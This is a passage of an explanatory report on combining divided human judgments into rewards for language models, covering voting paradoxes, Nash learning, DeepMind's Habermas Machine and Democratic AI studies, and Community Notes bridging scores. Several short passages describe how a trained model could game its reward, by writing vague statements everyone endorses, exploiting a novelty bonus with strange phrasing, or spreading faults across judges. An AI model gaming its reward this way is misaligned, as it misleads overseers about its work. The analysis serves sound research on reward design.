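Here ψ(x, f, y) is the predicted rating from a person with features f, such as age or region, f₁ to f_N describe a representative sample of the population, and W is the aggregation rule. Because W combines predicted ratings for this sample, developers can still give everyone else their proper weight if young city-dwellers wrote most of the labels. The choice of W determines how disagreement affects the reward. Suppose everyone rates one answer 2, while half the population rates another 3 and the rest rate it 1. The two answers have the same average, but multiplying the ratings favors the first, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Taking the lowest rating of any group would resemble a crude bridging score, and a median is harder to shift by exaggerating.

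This version can also use people's reasons. Conitzer and colleagues suggest training a model to turn a person's free-form comments into ratings, which could then help train ψ. Comments from a discussion could be used in the same way. But the people whose ratings ψ predicts have not discussed the new prompt. If ψ is trained on data from people who rated alone, it will predict opinions from before a discussion, and the jury's main advantage will be lost.

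Another proposal replaces the reward with a simulated collective decision. A voting rule uses the predicted ratings to pick one winning answer, and the policy learns to imitate that answer through supervised training. The rule could also pick several winners and merge them into a list of typical answers, which would suit a question like the city charge better than a single recommendation.

Heitzig's *Reinforcement Learning from Collective Human Feedback (RLCHF)* sketches a version built on vodle, a voting tool designed to find consensus. Evaluators assess every possible answer to a prompt, and vodle converts their assessments into a desirable probability for each answer. These probabilities train a collective preference model, which then guides the fine-tuning. Unlike a single winner, the probabilities can show that a group was divided. Heitzig reports no trained model.

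### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Majority preferences can form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle, with only three raters. Suppose one ranks the answers about the city charge A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. The last rater opposes the charge but dislikes fence-sitting even more than the opposite view. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The group therefore has no favourite, even though each rater's ranking is consistent.

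No scalar reward can represent a cycle in which two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows why for a Bradley-Terry model. To predict a two-thirds majority, the model must score the winner log 2, or about 0.69, above the loser. The three gaps around the cycle would then add up to 2.08, but the gaps between fixed scores always add up to zero around a cycle. The model's best fit gives all three answers the same score, so the policy stays where it was, as it would if the raters had no preferences.

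A more capable reward model doesn't help. It scores a numerical summary of each answer. Dong and colleagues show that a coarse summary loses information by treating different answers as the same, while a detailed one reveals more preference cycles, which no score can fit. In their experiments on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

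Researchers disagree about how often real groups produce cycles. If all possible rankings were equally common, cycles would become more likely as people and options were added, but real opinions are not spread evenly. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) mention several studies that argue cycles are rare in practice, but add that the field has not fully accepted this.

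Arrow's impossibility theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, shows that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. He required that if everyone prefers A to B, the group does too, and that the group's ordering of A and B depend only on how individuals order those two options (independence of irrelevant alternatives). He proved that only dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meet all these requirements.

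Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, overstates the case in concluding that no unique voting rule can train a model through RLHF while respecting democratic norms. This follows only if independence of irrelevant alternatives is a democratic norm, and most familiar voting rules violate it. In the five-rater example, Borda violates it because A would win by 3 to 2 if C were removed, although nobody's view of A and B would have changed. That is a defect, particularly when a language model generates the options, but it is much less serious than dictatorship. Conitzer and colleagues conclude, more usefully, that developers must relax independence and should then compare rules by their other properties. Mishra's advice that developers publish their voting rule along with the model is sound whether or not independence counts as a democratic norm.

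The theorem also applies only to rules that combine rankings into a single ranking, so it doesn't cover rules that use numerical ratings, such as the version of RLCHF with predicted ratings, or rules that return probabilities. It doesn't show how often a given rule will fail in practice, either.

Pairwise choices reveal little about how strongly people feel. Suppose 70% of raters value A one unit more than B, and 30% value B five units more than A. If their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, A wins 51% of comparisons, even though B is worth 0.8 units more on average. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each person, instead of one, can be enough to recover the different types of rater, under certain assumptions about their preferences. Members of a deliberating jury each judge several answers, so they could provide the additional comparisons with little extra effort.

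### Single scores, lotteries and proportional shares

When preferences form a cycle, a developer can train the policy to give different answers with set probabilities instead of ranking them. One option is a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities chosen so that people are at least as likely to prefer an answer drawn from it as one drawn from any other set. In the three-rater cycle, each answer gets a probability of one third. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability.

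Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to whole policies and does not need a scalar reward. The policy plays against other policies, often earlier versions of itself, and its payoff is the probability, estimated by a preference model, that people prefer its answer to its opponent's. At equilibrium, no other policy beats it more than half the time. As in RLHF, developers usually add a KL penalty.

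The best argument for Nash learning is its worst-case guarantee. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Gölz and colleagues about distortion, which is the highest average welfare any policy could achieve divided by the average welfare the chosen policy achieves. The proof assumes that people value each answer between 0 and 1 and choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, where η measures how reliably their choices follow their values. For large η, Nash learning's distortion is at most about η/2, and no method that gets one comparison from each person can guarantee a lower distortion. The worst-case distortion of RLHF without a KL penalty is at least about η and could be as high as the order of η². Because even the best guarantee gets weaker as η grows, the result is a reason to collect richer judgments as well as to change the algorithm.

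RLHF and Nash learning can both ignore minority preferences. If 50.1% of people prefer A to B and those are the only options, both methods give A every time when there is no KL penalty. A tiny shift in opinion would switch them entirely to B. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an answer's probability should instead reflect the share of people who rank it first.

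Pairwise data does not reveal these shares exactly, but it does set a ceiling. Everyone who ranks an answer first also chooses it in every comparison, so its share of first choices cannot exceed its lowest win rate against any rival. The method of Kim and colleagues makes each answer's probability proportional to this ceiling. The table applies four methods to the two examples above, with no KL penalty:

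| Method | Five raters | 23 voters |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF on individual labels (Borda) | B | Z |
| RLHF on majority labels (Copeland) | A | three-way tie |
| Nash learning (maximal lottery) | A | X 27%, Y 64%, Z 9% |
| Kim and colleagues' proportional method | A 60%, B 40% | X 28%, Y 38%, Z 34% |

For the five raters, the proportional method recovers the true shares of first choices. For the 23 voters, it comes close to the true shares, which are 35% for X, 39% for Y and 26% for Z.

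Kim and colleagues also prove that no method can both guarantee every group some proportional share and always choose a Condorcet winner, because giving that winner all the probability leaves none for the options other people prefer. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, people preferred the choices of RLHF and Nash learning to a random film 78% and 77% of the time, but each gave no probability to at least one group's favourite film. The proportional method gave every group's favourite at least 49% of its proportional share, but people preferred its choices to a random film only 60% of the time.

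There is less evidence for language models. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters and compared it with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on preference labels without a separate reward model. On an artificial task about favourite colours, the proportional method lowered the win rate against the original model from 86% to 62%, but the worst-served group got 9% of its proportional share instead of almost none. On more realistic prompts the differences were mostly small, partly because the study relied on another model to estimate which group each answer suited.

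Proportional shares make sense for matters of taste or value, but they would be a mistake for questions of fact. If 40% of raters believe a false claim about traffic in other cities, the model should not repeat it 40% of the time. Even on a question of values, a user who asks once sees only one answer and may never learn that the others exist. A single answer that sets out the main positions would often serve that user better than one position chosen at random.

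Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, offer another way to protect minorities. They assume each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features of the outcomes. Developers can then summarise a model by the average effect of its choices on those features, and each person's welfare is a linear function of that summary. Developers can maximise total welfare while capping the harm to any individual or group. This requires a separate estimate of each person's preferences, which the pooled, anonymous labels of ordinary RLHF do not provide.

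### When a group's reasons contradict its conclusion

A group that gives reasons can contradict itself in a way that a group of silent voters cannot. Suppose an answer deserves a reward only if it is both accurate and safe, and three judges assess it:

| | Accurate? | Safe? | Reward it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

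Suppose judges reward an answer only if they find it both accurate and safe. Two thirds find it accurate and two thirds find it safe, but only one third find it both. The reward is 1 if the group votes on accuracy and safety separately and derives the reward from those results, but 0 if it votes directly on whether to reward the answer. This conflict is called the discursive dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager drew attention to it in the 1980s, in courts where several judges rule on the same case. Numerical scores reduce the conflict but do not remove it. Multiplying the two shares gives a reward of 0.44, although only a third of the judges approve of the answer as a whole.

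Voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion lead to different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges is right 70% of the time about each premise (that an answer is accurate, and that it is safe), and their errors are independent. When an answer is both accurate and safe, voting on the premises approves it 61% of the time, and voting on the conclusion 48%. When an answer is accurate but unsafe, voting on the premises wrongly approves it 17% of the time, and voting on the conclusion 11%. Under these assumptions, voting on the conclusion is safer when approving a harmful answer is much worse than rejecting a good one. Voting on the premises approves more good answers and lets developers see which fault the judges found.

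A model trained on premise votes could also learn to exploit them by writing answers with several faults, each of which only one judge notices. Every premise would then pass by a majority, even though most judges would reject the answer.

A better voting rule can't remove the dilemma entirely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a result by Dietrich and List that closely parallels Arrow's theorem. It covers rules that accept any consistent set of individual judgments, respect unanimity, and decide each proposition only by the votes on that proposition. If the propositions are connected as they are here, the only such rules that always give complete and consistent group judgments are dictatorships. The theorem doesn't apply to voting on the premises, because that method ignores the votes on the conclusion.

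One design that Conitzer and colleagues suggest would build this choice into training. Raters would justify their rankings by saying how well each answer meets each principle on a fixed list. The system would learn a separate score for each principle and then how to combine the scores. This would preserve more of a group's reasoning than a single label does. But the separate scores work like votes on premises, so an answer could score well on every principle even though most raters would reject it.

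### How far discussion reduces these conflicts

Discussion can prevent cycles without making people agree if it leads them to see the options as points on a common scale, such as from most to least favourable to the charge. Preferences are single-peaked if everyone has a favourite point on the scale and likes the other options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Majority preferences then cannot form a cycle, and with an odd number of voters the median voter's favourite wins every pairwise vote.

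In the three-rater cycle, the opponent of the charge who ranks the answers C, A, B is the only rater whose ranking does not fit the scale. If discussion persuaded that rater that a neutral answer is closer to their view than a recommendation in favour, their ranking would become C, B, A, and B would beat both of the other answers by 2 to 1.

List and colleagues tested this idea with data from deliberative polls. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single scale, before and after deliberation. The share tended to rise, especially on issues that had received little public attention and among people who seemed to have learned more. Participants did not generally agree more about which option was best, so growing consensus cannot explain the result.

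Other kinds of discussion may have the opposite effect. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (Rafiee Rad and Roy, 2021) reports simulations in which discussion tended to create cycles when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions. A quick chat between annotators would lack the safeguards of a deliberative poll. Some philosophers also object that a common scale leaves out legitimate concerns. The rater who wanted a definite recommendation had a reasonable view of what makes an answer useful, but the group ignores that view if everyone considers only support for the charge.

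Different rules can choose different winners even when preferences are perfectly single-peaked. The five raters at the start of this section, for example, have single-peaked preferences on the scale from A to C. A is the median rater's favourite and the Condorcet winner, yet Borda and ordinary RLHF choose B. Discussion can remove the cycles that no score can represent, but developers still have to choose between a majority's favourite and a broadly acceptable compromise.

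The discursive dilemma can be easier to resolve. With three judges split as in the table, changing any one judge's mind about either premise makes the two procedures agree. If Judge 3 learns that the supposed error was actually correct, both procedures approve the answer. If Judge 1 comes to see a danger that only Judge 2 had noticed, both reject it. Discussion should help more with accuracy, which a judge can often demonstrate with a source or a calculation, than with safety, where judges may differ over how much risk is acceptable. Developers need to decide in advance whether the votes on the premises or on the conclusion set the reward when a split remains, because deciding afterwards would mean choosing the verdict themselves.

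## What have experiments with human discussion groups trained models to do?

Researchers at Google DeepMind have trained language models to write statements that the members of a divided group will endorse. They used people's judgments to fine-tune the models with supervised learning and to select among finished drafts. In a separate project, DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train a policy to win people's votes, but that policy divides money in a game and does not write text.

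### Predicting who will agree

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) started with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. People in the UK, in groups of four or five, each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. The model used these opinions to draft statements that the group might agree on. Each member then rated their agreement with each statement and the statement's quality on separate seven-point scales.

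The researchers fine-tuned Chinchilla to imitate statements with high quality ratings. They ignored agreement at this stage so that the drafts would continue to take a range of positions. They used the agreement ratings to train a reward model, which takes the question, one person's opinion and one statement, and predicts how much that person will agree with the statement. Unlike an ordinary RLHF reward model, it can score the same statement differently for different people. It is a working version of the predicted ratings in RLCHF, but it uses a person's written opinion instead of features such as age or region.

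For each new question, the fine-tuned model wrote 16 drafts and the reward model scored each draft for every member of the group. A social welfare function then combined the scores:

W = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here n is the number of people, uᵢ is the predicted agreement of person i, and α sets how much extra weight goes to the least satisfied. At α = 0, W is the plain average. As α approaches 1 it becomes the geometric mean, and as α grows without limit it becomes the lowest score in the group. Suppose four people's scores are 6, 6, 6 and 2 for one draft and 5, 5, 5 and 4 for another. The first draft has the higher average (5 to 4.75), but the second has the higher geometric mean (4.7 to 4.6) and the higher lowest score (4 to 2).

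In an experiment with 224 people, Bakker and colleagues compared the full system, which selected statements by average predicted agreement, with Chinchilla prompted to do the same task. Groups agreed more with the full system's statement 80% of the time when the prompt contained examples and 82% when it did not. The full system's advantage over the fine-tuned model without selection was much smaller, comparable to its 59% win rate over a 1.4-billion-parameter version of itself. So most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on quality ratings, not from selection by predicted agreement.

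Participants also preferred the system's best statement to the best opinion from another member of their group 65% of the time, although nobody had written those opinions to win agreement. The statements depended on who was in the group. When the researchers secretly left out someone's opinion, that person's agreement was about half a point lower on the seven-point scale, while quality ratings hardly changed. These figures exclude about 30% of the participants, who rated the same statement inconsistently when they saw it twice.

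Bakker and colleagues compared three welfare functions, which selected statements by the average, the product or the lowest of their scores. No function did better than the others at the kind of welfare it was meant to maximise. The one reliable difference was the opposite of the intended effect, since statements chosen by the average did better on the lowest rating than statements chosen to maximise it.

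One of their examples suggests why. Four people discussed whether to ban smoking in the home, and three of them opposed a ban. The full system's statement also opposed it, and received ratings of 5, 7, 3 and 7. The fine-tuned model without selection proposed a ban where children are present, and received 4, 6, 2 and 4. The statement against a ban has the higher average, product and lowest score, so the choice of rule makes no difference. That statement takes the majority's side, and the supporter of a ban gave it the 3. An aggregation rule can protect a minority only if some of the drafts are more acceptable to the minority and less popular with the majority.

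### The Habermas Machine, step by step

A larger system followed, which its developers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with groups of up to five people. Each question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each person has five minutes to write a private opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
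2. A generator, a fine-tuned version of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, reads all the opinions and drafts 16 group statements.
3. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The Schulze method, a ranked voting rule, picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The system repeats this simulated election with new drafts to produce several statements.
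5. The participants rate and rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's winner.
6. Each person writes a private critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements, again through simulated elections.
7. The participants rank the revised statements and then choose between the winning revision and the winner from step 5.

Under the Schulze method, near-identical drafts do not split the vote, which matters when one model writes all the candidates. If a majority prefers one draft to each of the others in head-to-head comparisons, that draft always wins. For the five raters who ranked answers about the city charge, the method would therefore pick A, the majority's favourite, whereas ordinary RLHF picks B. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain that the averaging in the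 2022 system assumed that strength of feeling is comparable between people, and might have rewarded those who exaggerated.

The training data came from 2,473 people in 578 groups. As in 2022, the generator learned to imitate statements that participants had rated as high quality. The reward model learned from participants' rankings, which the researchers converted into pairwise preferences and fitted with a Bradley-Terry model. Tessler and colleagues' methods summary describes no step in which reinforcement learning trains the generator to raise the reward model's score. The predicted votes determine which draft a group sees but do not change the generator's weights.

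The difference from reinforcement learning is partly one of degree. Bakker and colleagues compare their fine-tuning to expert iteration, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model generates answers, a filter keeps the good ones and the model trains on those. But their filter used quality ratings, so even if the fine-tuning counts as reinforcement learning, it did not train the generator to produce group agreement. They chose selection because it let them change the welfare function after training, and they cited work in which selection performed as well as reinforcement learning or better.

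### What the groups preferred

In all, 5,734 people in the UK took part in the Habermas Machine project. To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. Mediators received some training and a bonus for each statement their group preferred. The other members chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time.

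That is a modest lead over amateurs. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still agreed with them more after a statistical adjustment for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found them clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The main practical advantage is speed, since the machine takes seconds and the mediators took several minutes.

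The critiques made a clearer difference. Across three further cohorts with 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement to the original in 64% to 68% of final votes. People might prefer a revision just because they have put in more effort by then, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which some of the second-round statements did not use the critiques. Groups ranked these below the statements that did.

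Participants also moved closer together on the issues themselves. The researchers subtracted the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's, so a group split four to one scores 60 percentage points. This gap grew by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person joining the majority adds 40 points, so the average change equals about one such switch in every five groups. In one cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

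Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge. People seem to need a common text to react to, but it may not have to be written by a machine. In an exploratory analysis, groups that had preferred the human mediator's statement converged to a similar degree.

Minorities had more influence over the revised statements than over the first ones. To measure influence, Tessler and colleagues converted every opinion and statement into a list of numbers and located it on a line from "disagree" to "agree". In divided groups, the minority made up 29% of members on average. Its opinions had a weight of 29% in the position of the first statements and 36% in the position of the revisions. This measure does not capture whether a statement kept the minority's reasons. People who changed their minds, however, were more likely to join the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds,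 while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

Tessler and colleagues removed components of the system one at a time and report in their 2026 paper that the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement. In the 2022 system, fine-tuning had contributed more than selection. The two systems differ in their data and voting rule, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. If the newer result holds, the generator can write statements that groups like but does not do so reliably, a weakness that reinforcement learning could correct.

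The project ended with a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. In three weekly one-hour sessions, every group discussed the same nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39% to 51%, but opinions on Brexit did not change. Unlike a deliberative poll, the assembly heard no experts and had no stage for establishing facts, so participants could draw only on one another's knowledge.

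### Reinforcement learning on votes

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) optimised a policy to win people's votes in an investment game. In each of ten rounds, four players receive coins and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and the policy decides how to share it out.

Suppose one player receives 10 coins a round, the other three receive 2 each, and everyone contributes everything. The 16 coins grow to 25.6. If the referee shares them equally, each player gets 6.4, and the rich player would have done better by contributing nothing. If the referee instead returns 1.6 coins for every coin contributed, the rich player gets 16 and the others get 3.2 each. Players who dislike the result can hold back their coins in later rounds, so a popular rule has to both seem fair and keep people contributing.

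Training with live players would have been too slow and expensive. Koster and colleagues instead trained neural networks to imitate the play of several thousand earlier participants. Each simulated player took part under two sharing rules, 1 and 2, and voted for rule 1 with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 · [R₁ − R₂]))

where R₁ and R₂ are the player's total payouts under the two rules, divided by the coins the player received each round. This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula in RLHF. The policy earned its reward by winning these votes against the strongest rival rule the researchers had found, which pays players according to the fraction of their coins they contribute. Training took 10,000 updates, each based on 2,048 simulated votes.

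New human players then tried the trained policy and one rival for ten rounds each and voted on which to use in a final, paid block. Each option's chance of being used equalled its share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting for the one they liked less.

| Rival | Human votes | Share for the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 776 | 66% |
| 1.6 times each player's own contribution | 740 | 61% |
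| Shares based on the fraction of coins contributed | 1,744 | 55% |
| Policy trained on perfectly self-interested simulated players | 736 | 57% |
| Human referees with about an hour's training | 244 | 62% |

The trained policy also paid people according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. *Deep mechanism design* describes the policy as overcompensating contributions when all players start with the same number of coins, presumably because this teaches newcomers faster that contributing pays. When starting wealth was most unequal, the policy received 47% of the vote against its strongest rival and had no reliable advantage.

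When wealth was unequal, the policy trained on self-interested simulated players paid mainly the three poorer players, who held most of the votes. Once real people played, the rich players soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less, and the policy lost votes even among the poorer players. Any project that replaces a jury with a model of one runs the same risk, because a policy can only learn what a group wants if the simulated group behaves like the real one.

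Democratic AI shows that reinforcement learning on predicted votes can produce rules that real voters prefer. But the players never discussed the rules, so each of them judged separately after a shared experience. Their votes were also fairly easy to predict, since payouts explained most of how people voted. It is much harder to predict how a jury will judge an answer about road charges after the jury has heard from a hospital cleaner. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that the method could harm a minority to benefit the majority, and suggest adding protections for minorities to the training objective.

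### Is agreement the right target?

People can endorse a statement because it is vague. Everyone in the jury divided over the city charge could accept "the city should find a solution that is fair to all road users", but that gives residents and commuters no useful information. The ratings for clarity and informativeness suggest that the Habermas Machine mostly avoids such statements, but it only picks the best of 16 drafts from a model trained on quality ratings. Reinforcement learning would optimize much more strongly for what the reward model predicts people will accept, and writing empty statements is an obvious way to raise that score.

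Endorsement is also weak evidence of accuracy. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not check facts and that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement. If all five members of a group are wrong about traffic in other cities, a statement that repeats the mistake may well win the simulated election.

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, concludes that the process is not deliberation because the participants never argue with one another. They write opinions and rank statements in private, and the machine does the rest. The critiques come closest to an exchange of reasons, since people respond to a text that draws on everyone's views, but nobody can ask another member what they meant. The live chats in *Cicero* suggest that this could matter for accuracy. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the experimental findings but argues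 that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues concede in the 2024 paper that private mediation gives up body language and the chance to build relationships.

Palomo Hernández raises a deeper objection, to the goal of consensus itself. He argues that the developers misread Habermas, for whom people in a discussion must be open to agreement but need not reach it, and any agreement must remain open to challenge. If a machine is built to produce agreement, persistent disagreement counts as a failure, although discovering that two positions are irreconcilable can be useful. He goes too far in claiming that the design rules out ending without agreement. The system always returns a statement, but participants can reject it in their ratings, and about three fifths of the groups in the cohort described above were still divided afterwards. Tessler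 and colleagues add that a statement can describe a range of views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement.

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues give the mediator a narrower job that excludes gathering opinions and managing live discussion, which human moderators or other software could handle. They also defend the explicit voting step as a transparent way to control whose views count, which designers could adjust to give minorities more weight. This is a reasonable answer for a citizens' assembly, which can supply experts and live debate, but a training pipeline has neither unless developers add them. The 2022 comparison of welfare functions also gives reason to doubt that changing the voting rule alone would help minorities much.

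Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, accept that such systems can reveal hidden common ground, but oppose using their outputs as binding decisions. In their view, a group has no single will independent of the procedure used to find it. A synthesis should therefore show possible directions, like a compass, and report irreconcilable tensions as well as agreement. Their argument is about public policy, but it is also relevant to training. Once developers optimise a model towards a group's statement, its users can't see who disagreed or reopen the question. Rewarding answers that describe the group's remaining disagreement would address part of this objection.

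### What a direct test against RLHF would need

None of these experiments shows whether training a language model on a group's verdict produces a better model than training it on separate ratings. Bakker and colleagues compared their system with prompted models, a version without selection and human opinions. Tessler and colleagues ran seven evaluation experiments, which compared their system with human mediators, reduced versions of the system and unmediated groups. Neither project trained a model with RLHF for comparison.

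A fair test would use one base model, one set of prompts and three teams of raters with the same total working time. Members of the first team would rate answers separately. Members of the second would exchange reasons before rating, and would therefore produce fewer labels. Members of the third would write down their reasons and reconsider their ratings alone, to control for the effect seen in *MicroTalk*. Developers would fit a reward model to each team's labels, then train the base model against each reward model with the same reinforcement learning algorithm and the same limit on KL divergence.

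The choice of evaluators could decide the outcome, because people who judge quickly and alone resemble the RLHF team, while people who discuss the answers first resemble the other team. The test therefore needs both kinds of evaluator, all newly recruited. It also needs some questions with known answers, and it should report results for minorities separately. If people preferred one model 55% of the time, the experimenters would need about 780 independent choices for an 80% chance of detecting that preference, and more if the evaluators sat in groups and influenced one another.

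The Habermas Machine cannot directly replace the discussion team in this test, because its generator takes five opinions as input and a chatbot receives only a user's question. Developers could store a panel's written opinions, use the reward model to predict how each panellist would rank the chatbot's answers, and hold a simulated election. The election would identify only a winner, without scoring the other answers, so they would also need a rule for turning the result into rewards. The simplest rule gives the winner a reward of 1 and the rest 0. With 16 answers, GRPO would then assign the winner an advantage of about +3.9 and each of the others about −0.26.

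DeepMind has published the questions and human feedback behind the Habermas Machine, so researchers could run a cheaper experiment first. They could train one generator by reinforcement learning on the simulated election and another on a reward model that ignores who holds which opinion, then let new groups choose between the two generators' statements.

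## Can the ratings of a divided community be used as a reward?

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, collects far more judgments than the Habermas Machine. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to all its users only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers September 2025 to March 2026, draws on 35.5 million ratings.

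Some of the people who run Community Notes, together with academic researchers, have proposed using these ratings as a reward for training language models. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a training run that follows the proposal. But there is plenty of evidence about how the community rates model-written notes, and X already uses one model tuned on community data.

### How the bridging score works

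A rater marks a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the algorithm counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. The algorithm then fits one formula to all the ratings. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give its core:

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here r is the predicted rating of note n by rater u, and μ is the global mean. The rater intercept i_u is high for people who find most notes helpful. The rater factor f_u represents the rater's viewpoint, and the note factor f_n measures how much the note appeals to one viewpoint over the other. Their product raises the predicted rating when the two match and lowers it when they clash. The note intercept i_n is the approval that the other terms don't explain, and it is used as the bridging score. X publishes notes that score above about 0.4, according to the news site Indicator.

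To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the global mean is 0.5, all rater intercepts are zero, and 80% of raters have a factor of +1 while the other 20% have −1.

| Note | Rating from the 80% | Rating from the 20% | Average rating | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Acceptable to both | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Loved by one side, tolerated by the other | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 |

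For the partisan note, the formula gives 1 = 0.5 + i_n + f_n and 0 = 0.5 + i_n − f_n, so f_n is 0.5 and i_n is 0, which means that viewpoint explains all of its support. The second note has a factor of 0 and an intercept of 0.2. A reward based on average ratings would favour the partisan note, while one based on the intercept would favour the note that both sides accept.

In this example the intercept is the midpoint between the two sides' ratings, minus the global mean. The size of each side therefore doesn't affect it, but strong support from one side can make up for lukewarm support from the other, as the third note shows. To guard against this, X also has a filter that, according to R Street, holds back notes whose support comes mainly from one end of the political spectrum, even if most raters liked them.

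The example also leaves out regularisation, a penalty that pulls every score towards zero. The penalty is fixed, so its effect shrinks as ratings accumulate, and a note with few ratings scores lower than an equally good note with many. Suppose the penalty carries as much weight as five ratings, and raters score a note 0.2 higher than the rest of the formula predicts. The note's intercept would be 0.10 after five ratings and 0.18 after 45.

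The algorithm infers raters' factors from who has agreed with whom, without asking about their politics. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, note that on X these factors closely follow political ideology, from left (negative) to right (positive). This matters for any question that divides people in another way. In the city charge example, 96% of the 70 residents and 20% of the 30 commuters approved of recommending the charge (answer A), while 64% of residents and 80% of commuters approved of explaining its effects (answer B). If the rater factor separated residents from commuters, B would win by 0.22 to 0.08. But if both groups were spread evenly between left and right, 73% of each political side would approve of A and 69% would approve of B. A, the majority's favourite, would then win by 0.23 to 0.19, because the score would reward agreement between left and right rather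 than between residents and commuters.

A bridging score does not identify the best-informed raters either. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that once the model has accounted for ideology, it gives every rater equal influence over its estimate of a note's quality.

### From a score to a reward

Li and colleagues call their proposal reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). A reward model predicts how various types of rater would rate a draft note. The system combines these predictions into the draft's expected note intercept, which becomes the reward for fine-tuning the language model. In the example above, if the reward model predicted an average rating of 0.8 from raters at +1 and 0.6 from raters at −1, the draft's reward would be 0.2. RLCF is thus close to the version of RLCHF that applies its aggregation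 rule after reward modelling.

Predicted ratings have a practical advantage over live ones. R Street found that, among notes that got a verdict, the median time to reach it was about six hours, which is far too long for a training loop that scores thousands of drafts. A simulated panel can also give every draft the same number of ratings, so no draft loses reward because few people saw it.

Li and colleagues warn that a policy trained only on the expected intercept would quickly settle on safe, bland text. They suggest an additional reward, for which they give no formula, for notes that are stylistically new or that take a different approach to framing or research, with human-written notes as examples to learn from. Suppose nine of ten drafts are nearly identical and have an expected intercept of 0.30, while the tenth uses a kind of source that the others don't and has an expected intercept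 of 0.25. A novelty bonus of 0.10 would raise the tenth draft's reward to 0.35, the highest in the batch, and training would make similar drafts more common.

The bonus could also lead to reward hacking, because strange phrasing is novel too. Developers could limit this by giving the bonus only to drafts that the reward model predicts will pass the publication threshold. The reward model is a bigger worry, because it would be trained mostly on ratings of notes that people wrote, and then have to score a policy's notes that look less and less like them. Li and colleagues raise a related concern that the bridging algorithm, which X calibrated on human writing, might give too much weight to a model's polish.

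### Do separate ratings count as collective reasoning?

Most Community Notes raters judge alone. They can choose tags to explain a rating, such as "Argumentative or biased language", but they don't have to answer anyone else's reasons. RLCF would therefore reward the pooled judgments of individuals, which the strict definition doesn't count as collective reasoning. People exchange reasons mainly in the notes. On a post about the city charge, the commuter who knows about the hospital cleaners' early shift can inform other raters by writing a note, but not by only clicking "not helpful".

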